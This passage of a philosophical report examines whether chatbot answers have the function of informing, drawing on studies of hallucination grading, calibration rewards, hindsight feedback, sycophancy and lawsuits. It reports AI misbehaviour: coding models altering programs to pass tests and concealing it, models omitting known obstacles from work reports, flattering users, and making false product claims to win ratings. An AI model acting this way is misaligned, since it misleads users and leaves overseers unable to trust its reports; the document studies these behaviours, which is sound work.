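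Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

"Error" has a narrower meaning in some of this theory than it does for a user. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version treats whatever the documents contain as fact. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 argument can count real falsehoods as errors, but it assumes that the training text contains none. It therefore explains why a model may do worse than its sources, but not the misconceptions it learns from them.

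Chatbots don't have to make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never does. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Such a program would predict human text very badly, so next-token training doesn't produce one. Later training could move a model toward this behavior if saying "I don't know" earned enough reward.

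### Why guessing pays

Graders usually give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so the best policy is to answer every question.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common training method in which the effect is easy to see. The model answers each question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

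Suppose a model answers an obscure question eight times. One answer is right by luck, six are wrong, and one is "I don't know." The right answer gets +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer.

The tests that developers use to compare finished models have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score below an answer containing made-up facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more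 than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore keep o4-mini, even though it misleads people more.

Under this grading, guesses are more like Graham's sperm than his hearts. A wrong guess is penalized no more than silence, so a habit of guessing can persist even if only one guess in fifty is right. Only true guesses are rewarded, so their truth explains why the habit persists. The model's answers may therefore have the function of stating truths and still be wrong much too often for the woman with the painkiller to rely on them.

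This grading also rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. That is a more serious fault if assertion is for sharing knowledge, as Kelp and Simion hold, than if it is only for producing true beliefs.

### A price for being wrong

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worth, on average:

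p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The average score from answering is above zero only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the average score when p is above L / (1 + L). This is the same calculation the walker makes about the mountain hut, except that the loss is to the model's score rather than to the walker.

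| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 80% sure | Average score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, guessing always pays unless the model is certain to be wrong. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 version does.)

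In the training example, a penalty of 3 would give the right answer among the eight +2.03, each wrong one −0.57, and "I don't know" +1.38. The seven attempts at an answer would average about −0.20, so training would now push the model towards saying "I don't know".

Penalties for wrong answers are common in exams and in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can choose to guess only when guessing is harmless. In 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and replies "I don't know" if its answers disagree.

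Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered all four models' scores. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell much further, from about 44% to 14%. When the question stated how "I don't know" would count, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error is evidently not enough to make it judge well how likely it is to be right. The experiment also used only instructions, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models with these penalties.

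Such training could also make a model too reluctant to answer. A model that always declines avoids stating falsehoods but doesn't inform anyone. If it replies "I don't know" all eight times, every reply gets the same reward, so the model has no difference in reward to learn from, even if it could have found the answer with more effort.

A single penalty also can't suit everyone. The woman with the painkiller needs a source that is right more than 99% of the time, so a wrong answer should lose the model 99 points, but the same penalty would keep it from recommending almost any restaurant.

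### Paying for honest confidence

If the model says how sure it is, each reader can apply their own threshold. Damani and colleagues train models to do this with a reward that adds a score for confidence to the usual score for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 60% scores 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A stated confidence of 100% scores 1 or −1, for an average of only 0.2. A stated confidence of 20% also averages 0.2.

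This reward prevents a model from doing well by giving absurd answers and correctly saying that it has no confidence in them. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so a likelier answer always earns more and one that is certainly wrong earns 0. But if developers replaced the squared term with the logarithmic penalty used in next-token training, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would then do better to give an absurd answer with no confidence, which would earn 0.

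Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered questions that required information from two paragraphs, but in two-thirds of cases the researchers had removed one or both. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

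| Measure | Base model | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the confidence score, the model lost almost no accuracy on the training task, and its calibration error there nearly disappeared. On other questions, rewarding correctness alone made calibration slightly worse than in the base model, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. In a separate experiment on math problems, calibration error was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with a version of the combined reward.

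A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave every answer 62% confidence. When one right answer and one wrong answer from Damani and colleagues' model were picked at random, the right one had higher confidence about 69% of the time. For the model trained only on correctness, the figure was 50%, which is chance.

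*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that even after calibration training, models tend to state the same few confidence levels for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* suggests one reason is that this training can learn only from confidence levels the model already produces. If a model never says "40% sure", training can't reward it for saying so when 40% would be right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes training a confidence estimate directly, without making the model write it as text, and reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

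### Owning up, and leaving things out

A model can also get a correct result in a way its user wouldn't accept. A coding model might fix a faulty program, or it might alter the program so that it passes the tests but still doesn't work. Either way, the model gets the same reward for passing the tests. If it lost that reward by admitting the trick, training would encourage it not to mention it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models in 2025 to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of how well the model had done the task. When the models misbehaved, their confessions rarely failed to reveal it.

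The confession and the answer could then have different functions. The answer might persist because it passes tests, and the confession because it correctly reports what the model did. When admitting a mistake doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, the confessions may be excellent even if the answers are no better. Confessing may also be fragile, since *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of their failures as unstable under reinforcement learning.

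Even very capable models sometimes leave problems out of ordinary reports on their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the two new models had similar results to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the omissions weren't simply failures to detect them. OpenAI had already held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported its work to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

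Suppose a model has to compare sales in three spreadsheets and can't find the third. It compares the other two and reports, "Sales rose by 4%." That may be true of the two it found, and a program that checked the sentence against them would reward it, but the user would think it covered all three. This resembles the paltering in the imaginary shop, except that it can happen even if nobody rewarded the model for pleasing a customer.

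We might expect these omissions if training graded the work more closely than the report, but they don't establish that this was the cause. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions substantially less common. The models can evidently report such obstacles, and whether they do depends partly on their instructions.

### Questions nobody can check

Correctness rewards need questions with known answers, but people also ask chatbots whether to leave their husbands, or why their grandmother stopped speaking to her sister. If training gives a model's mathematical answers the function of stating truths, it isn't obvious that its answers to these questions have that function too.

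Whether a model's answers to new questions have the function of informing depends on what training has strengthened. If correctness rewards strengthen a general disposition to work out what is true and say it, that disposition keeps its function on new questions, much as Graham and Millikan allow new products of learning to have derived functions. Similarly, a doctor may learn to diagnose from patients whose test results later show whether she was right, then use the same skill for the same purpose on a patient who will never have the test. If the rewards instead strengthen a separate trick for each kind of problem, the function extends only to the problems those tricks cover. A student who has memorised the answers to old exam papers likewise has no comparable skill to use on a new question.

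Experiments give mixed evidence on whether honesty learned on some questions carries over to others. In Damani and colleagues' study, training on one task hardly improved accuracy on others, but learning to state confidence honestly did carry over. *Split Personality Training* describes another method, self-report fine-tuning, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden aims that researchers had given them. But OLMo 3 came to agree with users' opinions more during a training stage that used correctness rewards, so rewarding truth on some questions doesn't reliably prevent flattery on others.

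All of these studies had to test models on things the researchers could check. The six other question sets in Damani and colleagues' study had known answers, like the training task. Researchers could partly overcome this limit by training on questions that are quick to check and testing on ones that take experts weeks to check, or on predictions about future events. For questions that nobody will ever be able to answer, they would have to rely on evidence about how the model produces its answers.

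Even if the function extends to such questions, the reliability may not, because they may fall outside what Graham calls normal conditions. A model trained on trivia to estimate its chances of being right might give confident advice about a marriage for the same reasons it gave confident answers about capital cities. The advice would have the function of stating the truth, but the person receiving it would still have little reason to believe it.

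### From true sentences to true beliefs

Correctness rewards can select for true sentences without anyone being informed, because a program can grade an answer by comparing it with the drug's label. A true sentence that reaches a reader may still mislead her, like the one about the spreadsheets. It can also fail to inform her because she can't follow it or it is so hedged that she ignores it.

Developers' reasons for using correctness rewards may partly connect those rewards to informing. If developers use them because earlier models trained that way gave people true beliefs, then informing helps explain why they keep training such models, just as turning screws helps explain why people keep making screwdrivers. But developers also have other reasons to reward correctness. A company that buys a coding model wants programs that run, and a program can run without anyone forming a belief about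 it.

Another approach is to score what happens to the user afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), before their study of the imaginary shop in *Machine Bullshit*. They let a customer talk to a chatbot, decide what to buy, and find out about the purchase before rating the conversation. They compared this with the usual practice of asking for a rating straight away.

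In the main experiment, the chatbot had access to the features of three products and the customer didn't. The customer could buy one product or nothing. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a £400 product would have been suitable was worth 0.8.

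Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available models has it. Buying a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot says that the cheapest one has 8K and she is 90% sure of this, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. The falsehood therefore scores 0.8 higher than the truth in an immediate rating based on what she expects. Once she has opened the box, the falsehood is worth −1, so the truth scores 1 higher in a later rating.

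The immediate rating is unreliable because the customer bases it on beliefs that the chatbot has influenced. In hindsight feedback, the outcome comes from a source the chatbot's sales talk can't change. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if a model simulates the outcomes and gets some wrong, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

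They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per setting, with a larger Llama model playing the customer and simulating the outcomes. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose, and real value ended above zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it. Hindsight also worked better than immediate feedback when the chatbots recommended restaurants and advised students on courses.

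Models trained with hindsight feedback only on the shopping task also improved on TruthfulQA and on tests for hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, whereas models trained with immediate feedback did worse than the original model. This is some evidence that models can learn to tell the truth in a setting where falsehoods have consequences and carry the habit over to questions where training attached no consequences to them.

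On Millikan's account, human assertion persists because hearers do well by responding to it. Hindsight feedback comes closer to this than a correctness reward does, because it depends on how things turn out for the hearer. But it rewards good outcomes, not true beliefs as such. A chatbot could steer a customer to the right television by making false claims about the others, and she would be just as pleased with it. If it falsely told her that none of the televisions was suitable, she might buy nothing and never find out that one would have suited her. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish partial hindsight, in which the evaluator sees only some of what happened, from a version in which the evaluator sees everything, as real customers rarely do.

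In an online study with real people, hindsight training improved both the results of their decisions and their satisfaction. But the training itself used simulated customers, who had no money to lose and need not be credited with beliefs. A proper function requires actual past effects. Training on simulated customers can make a chatbot good at informing people, but the chatbot hasn't informed anyone by the time the training ends.

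## Can users keep the function in place after release?

Once a company releases a chatbot, people believe its answers, act on them and sometimes find out whether they were true. If those experiences affect which chatbots survive, a chatbot's answers could acquire the function of informing through use, whatever its training rewarded. Williams and Bayne (2024) suggest in *Chatting with Bots* that something like this already happens. They argue that many uses of chatbots exist only because the output is informative enough, often enough, and that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist.

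Williams and Bayne offer this as one reason to take seriously the idea that chatbots can assert things, though they discuss it only briefly and give no usage figures. It fits Graham's definition of a proper function, since chatbots inform people, who benefit, and chatbots persist partly because of that benefit. It also suggests that the developer's benefit could take the place of the speaker's, since the developer of an informative chatbot gains subscribers.

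### From a true answer to the next version

Discovering that an answer was false doesn't change the model's weights, so a user's discovery can matter only through what people do next. She may stop using the chatbot, the developer may withdraw that version, or a record of the conversation may go into later training.

The more falsehoods users discover, the more likely they are to leave a chatbot. Suppose each user asks a chatbot 100 questions a month, and chatbot A gets 95 right while chatbot B gets 85 right. If users discover one falsehood in five, and each discovery has a 10% chance of making them leave, then each falsehood has a 2% chance of losing a user. After a month, A keeps 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of its users and B keeps 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so accuracy makes a large difference to which chatbot survives.

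If users discover only one falsehood in fifty, A keeps about 99% and B about 97%. B could easily make up the two points by being slightly friendlier. So the pressure towards truth should be strong where users discover mistakes without checking, as when a program crashes or a museum turns out to be shut, and weak for questions about medieval history.

Reputation also works less well with chatbots than it does between people. When Barney stops believing Annie, he stops believing the person who lied to him. But a developer can replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name. A user who decided last year whether to trust a chatbot's medical answers may be judging the current model by the record of an earlier one.

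Developers keep or withdraw whole versions of a model, not individual answers. They might keep a version that is excellent at programming but poor on drug interactions because programmers pay for it. Its medical answers would then persist even though they had done users little good.

Developers don't always wait for users to complain or leave. OpenAI soon withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. Such decisions may favour truthful versions, but they depend on the judgement of the developer's staff. They could help give a chatbot's answers the function of informing, provided the staff keep truthful versions because earlier ones informed people.

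Records of use are most valuable when they show how things turned out, as hindsight feedback does. An immediate thumbs-up comes too early to show this, but a user might return later to say that the suggested command deleted her files.

### What users notice and reward

People are not very good at noticing false or one-sided answers. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even with the story in front of them. Flattery can be even harder to recognise, because questions about one's own behaviour often have no answer to look up.

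Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

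In both experiments, people who received the flattering replies rated them about 9% higher for quality than people who received the critical replies rated theirs. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When describing the model in their own words, the two groups called it objective or fair about equally often.

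The experiment with real conflicts is weaker evidence than it may seem that people prefer flattery to honesty. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so people may have disliked it because it condemned them unfairly. The experiment with imagined conflicts was a fairer comparison because its critical reply matched what other people had concluded, and it found the same 13% difference. The *Science* version (Cheng et al., 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people.

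*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then chose which they would most like to continue talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third or so expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it was the most objective.

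Many people, then, seem to choose flattery for something other than information. But more than 45% chose one of the other two chatbots. That is a large market, so a developer could do well by selling a blunt chatbot even if most people don't want one.

Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared approval with accuracy more directly. They used instructions to create three versions of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, one that was mildly flattering and one that was strongly flattering. They also tested the model without these instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral test questions, but their accuracy differed greatly when a simulated user kept disputing their answers to TruthfulQA questions.

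In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, then rated that version on five-point scales. The table gives the statistically adjusted average ratings relative to the version that put accuracy first.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
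| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The most accurate version was the least popular, and people trusted it less than the ordinary version. Among the other three, approval hardly changed as accuracy fell from 60% to 9%. Developers who used such ratings to decide which version to keep would have a reason to reject the most accurate one, but little reason to prefer any one of the other three over the rest.

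However, the raters hadn't seen the TruthfulQA answers, and policy proposals have few facts that raters can check in a short conversation, so Naveed and Fain don't conclude that people knowingly prefer false answers. They also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have objected to how the accurate version disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. If so, developers could make the accurate version more popular without making it less accurate.

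The results people get may not correct their preferences either. In another study, 198 people wrote two emails, received feedback from one of the chatbot versions and revised them. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality didn't differ detectably between versions. Someone who judged the chatbots only by the finished email would have had little reason to choose the accurate one. More demanding tasks might have shown a difference.

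All of these experiments lasted minutes, and none followed people after a chatbot had misled them about something that mattered. Someone who says she would use a flattering chatbot again might change her mind after losing a friend by following its advice. But she would have to realise that the advice was to blame, which could be hard because the chatbot would probably have blamed the friend.

### Company, amusement and saved effort

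Williams and Bayne begin by noting that students use chatbots to write essays, academics to draft grant applications, and estate agents to write advertisements, while many people treat them as friends or romantic partners. A chatbot can serve most of these purposes well without informing its user. For example, an estate agent who asks for a cheerful description of a flat she has just visited doesn't expect to learn anything about the flat.

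These benefits don't all compete with informing. People ask a chatbot when the last bus leaves to avoid looking up the timetable, but it saves them no effort if the answer is wrong and they have to walk home. Company and amusement don't depend on correct information in the same way. A chatbot that remembers someone's birthday and asks about her day may keep her coming back even if half of what it says about history is false.

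Assertion between people also has several functions, so chatbots' answers may still have the function of informing even though chatbots are popular as companions. The test is whether people would use chatbots less if the answers stopped informing them, and Williams and Bayne seem to be right that they would. If every chatbot began to answer every factual question falsely, a great many people would surely stop asking.

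But this leaves open whether informing helps explain why a developer keeps one version rather than another. People may use chatbots because the answers are mostly true, but choose between them by price, speed and charm. Accuracy would then have to stay above some minimum, but users would put little pressure on developers to raise it further.

Whether users can keep the function in place may depend on whether functions require selection among competing variants. Graham doesn't require competition, so on his account it may be enough that mostly true answers keep people using chatbots. Theorists who do require it need evidence that more informative versions outcompete less informative ones, and the experiments on flattery suggest that this doesn't always happen.

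A developer could test this by improving accuracy for a randomly chosen half of its users, keeping tone and speed the same, and comparing how many in each half still use the chatbot a year later. It would have to compare them separately for each topic, because an increase among programmers would be little evidence of one among people who ask for marriage advice.

### What designers and users intend

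Some philosophers avoid this uncertainty by looking to what people intend a chatbot to do. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. He compares the model to a thermostat whose display states the temperature. The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state truths.

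Wheeler thinks a model's sentences connect with the world because its designers set out to build something that uses words correctly, and succeeded. He doesn't think the model inherits the reference of names from its training text the way people inherit names from one another. In his view, the text supplies only data about sequences of words, much as his own philosophy books could supply data for someone counting how often philosophers write "and".

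He describes the result in Millikan's terms as a proper function intended by the designers. In this report's terms, it is a designed function, which needs no history of success. A clear advantage of this view is that we can say a new chatbot has failed if it tells the woman that a dangerous drug is safe, even if its training rewarded that sort of answer.

But a chatbot's designers may want it to tell the truth, please customers and make money, and they may not all care about the same goals. When a pleasing falsehood would keep a customer, these goals conflict, and it isn't clear whose intention determines what the answer is for.

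The deployment functions proposed in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* depend on users' intentions as well as designers'. The paper is mainly about what a model's internal states represent, so it has to explain how anyone's intentions could give these states functions when engineers don't design them individually and often don't know what they do.

The paper uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they intended the concrete to last, and the plates help it do so. The paper therefore holds that forming the plates is the minerals' function. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer questions about drugs, a state inside the model could have the function of tracking which drugs are dangerous, because it helps the model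 answer correctly.

The paper argues that defining function by current use suits researchers who study how models work internally better than a historical account does. They usually want to know how a model does what people now use it for, which may differ from what its training rewarded, and why it sometimes fails. This is a good reason for them to look at current use, but it is less useful for the historical question of why chatbots and their answers persist.

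The concrete also doesn't clearly favour intentions over history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted, then the plates helped explain why people went on making the concrete, and they would have a proper function as well. The two accounts differ about the first batch, before anyone knew how long it would last, and about recipes that never worked.

A deployment function is also easy to acquire because, unlike a proper function, it doesn't require any past successes. People have used tea leaves to predict the future for centuries, so by this definition predicting the future is a function of tea leaves, even though it has never worked. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for next week's lottery numbers gives it the function of predicting them. The user's intention gives us a standard for calling the numbers wrong, but no reason to expect them to be right.

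People's intentions can give a chatbot a purpose even if it never succeeds, but they don't determine which of its parts serve that purpose. A mineral in Roman concrete gets its function by contributing to what the builders wanted. If no Roman concrete had ever lasted in seawater, none of its minerals would have had the function of helping it last, because none would have done so. Likewise, if a chatbot never gave a correct answer about drugs, people could still intend it to inform them, but no state inside it would get a function from helping it do so.

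### Trustworthy at what?

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. An AI system has obligations of a sort because its functions determine what it ought to do. *Virtues for AI* notes that Kelp and Simion allow a function to come from either a system's designed purpose or its history of success. On their view, a system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to fulfil its functions in the way it was designed or selected to.

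The philosopher J. Adam Carter objects that this account faces a dilemma. If only functions of representing things, such as identifying a tumour, count towards trustworthiness, the account leaves open whether many useful systems are trustworthy, including AlphaCode, whose purpose is to write working programs. If all functions count, then so does the YouTube recommendation system's function of keeping people watching. The account then seems to make the system perfectly trustworthy if it does this perfectly by recommending conspiracy theories.

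Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts and deny that the result is absurd. They say the recommendation system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't one of its functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who reliably carries out orders to kill. Calling him trustworthy in that role doesn't mean what he does is good. Similarly, it may still be wrong to use the recommendation system or to leave it as it is.

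This reply is consistent, but it does little to reassure someone who asks a chatbot a question. If the function of a chatbot's answers is to win approval, the chatbot could be a perfectly trustworthy flatterer, and it would be fulfilling its function when it told the woman that she could drink. She needs it to be trustworthy at informing. On Kelp and Simion's account, it can be trustworthy in that way only if informing is one of its functions. The account therefore makes it more important to know whether informing is one of them, but doesn't settle whether it is.

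Another critic, Dong-yong Choi, doubts that having a function creates any obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer with the example of a satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs in a car. It never guides anyone, but it violates no obligation, because a device ought to fulfil its function only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. The same is true of a device installed in a car that nobody drives, since it never functions.

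Those cases are easy because we know how and where such a device is supposed to work. Its engineers could tell us, and other devices of the same type have guided drivers successfully. Suppose, though, that a chatbot never informs anybody even though people use it every day. Its designers specified only the result they wanted, true answers, and training produced a mechanism for generating text that the designers don't fully understand. Without past successes, we can't tell what normal functioning would be for it. The designers' intentions are enough to say that the chatbot is a failure, but not whether it is broken or was never capable of informing anyone.

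### Lawsuits and penalties

Even when users don't notice or mind a model's falsehoods, other people may make them costly for the developer by suing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe 13 complaints against the company from 13 and 14 October 2026, eight brought by the attorneys general of eight US states and five by private plaintiffs. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially for children. They also argue that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and give examples including dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

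Idaho's complaint describes how a chatbot could spread regardless of whether its answers are true. According to the passage quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, OpenAI's misleading claims about safety led people to trust ChatGPT more, which increased its number of users, their engagement and the company's revenue. If this is right, some people kept using ChatGPT because of what OpenAI told them about it, and their continued use is poor evidence that it informed them.

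These are allegations that the courts have yet to decide. OpenAI has replied that no system is perfect and that it will go on improving its protections, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

Penalties could support the function of informing the way social norms support it among people. If a developer makes its chatbot accurate for fear of being sued, users still keep listening because the answers inform them. The fear only helps keep the answers good enough to be worth listening to.

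How well this works depends on how much of the harm is discovered. Suppose a reassuring falsehood about a medicine pleases the customer and so earns the company an extra penny, and one such falsehood in ten million leads to a court award of £50,000. Each falsehood then costs the company half a penny on average, so it is still profitable. If the award were £500,000, the average cost would be five pence and the falsehood would lose money. Tracing ten times as many harms back to the chatbot would have the same effect as making the awards ten times larger.

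Lawsuits will mostly concern errors that cause serious harm. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the suits cite incorrect medical information that allegedly led to a user's overdose. People are unlikely to sue over a wrong date for a battle, although such errors are probably far more common. Lawsuits, like penalties in training, could also make chatbots too reluctant to answer.

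The suits may also change OpenAI's disclosures more than ChatGPT's answers. According to Engadget, the states want the company to disclose the risks of its products clearly and to stop practices they consider deceptive. OpenAI could meet the first demand with a prominent warning, without changing the answers. The warning might still help if it made people check more, because their checking could then influence ChatGPT's answers.

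### Answers that show their grounds

Checking would be easier if the chatbot had to show the basis for its answer. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that on topics such as health, law and politics, an AI system should be allowed to assert or deny something only if it can provide a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge. The certificate might combine citations with a record of the computation that others can audit. Without a certificate, the system would have to answer "Undetermined" and give a reason.

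The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we may assert a mathematical statement only when we have a construction that proves it. Applied to a model, it requires evidence rather than sufficient confidence. Even a model that is justifiably 99% sure the painkiller is safe may call it safe only if it can produce evidence that meets a declared standard. If a new trial changes the evidence, the answer has to change too, even if the model's confidence stays the same.

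Jülich also shows why a system needs to be able to answer "Undetermined". If a system answered either "safe" or "not safe" for every drug in some range, and always had a sound certificate for its answer, it would be a method for settling the safety of every drug in that range. Where no such method exists, a system that always gives a verdict must sometimes do so without a sound certificate.

For users, the main benefit would be easier checking, which made speakers more honest in Bruner's model, while harsher punishment didn't. Not everyone would have to check. If 100,000 people received the same answer about a drug and one in 500 opened the certificate, 200 people would see what the answer was based on, and any of them could report a mistake. If the developer had to respond to those reports, chatbots would have something closer to the reputation that keeps human speakers honest.

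A certificate shows only that an answer has adequate support, and a well-supported answer can still be false. Certificates can also be hard to read, and people may trust an answer more just because it has one. A developer that adopted the rule alone might also lose users to less careful competitors. Someone who wants to drink with her medicine and gets the answer "Undetermined" can ask another company's chatbot, and may get the answer that a glass or two is fine. The rule would therefore probably have to apply to all developers.

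## Does asserting require beliefs or something to lose?

Jülich's rule about when an AI system may assert something assumes that such a system can assert things. Many philosophers doubt this, even of systems whose output is for informing people. People keep making thermometers, for example, because earlier ones gave them true beliefs about the temperature, so a reading of 39°C has the proper function of informing whoever looks at it. But a thermometer that gives this reading for a child hasn't asserted that the child has a fever, and adding a loudspeaker that plays the words "thirty-nine degrees" doesn't seem to change this.

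A chatbot's answers might also have the function of informing without being assertions. What else they would need depends on what assertion is. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever divide theories of assertion into four groups, which define it by its norms, effects, causes, or commitments. A theory based only on effects could include chatbots fairly easily, because chatbots change what people believe. The other theories make it harder, because a statement may need to be caused by beliefs and intentions, and a speaker may need something to lose before anyone can hold it to a norm or a commitment.

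### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn think that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They allow that fine-tuning may provide the descriptive function. The sanction requirement comes from their view of assertion as a social practice with norms. The philosopher Peter Pagin illustrates this kind of view with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force.

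As Williams and Bayne explain the account, people can sanction a speaker only if three conditions hold:

1. They keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

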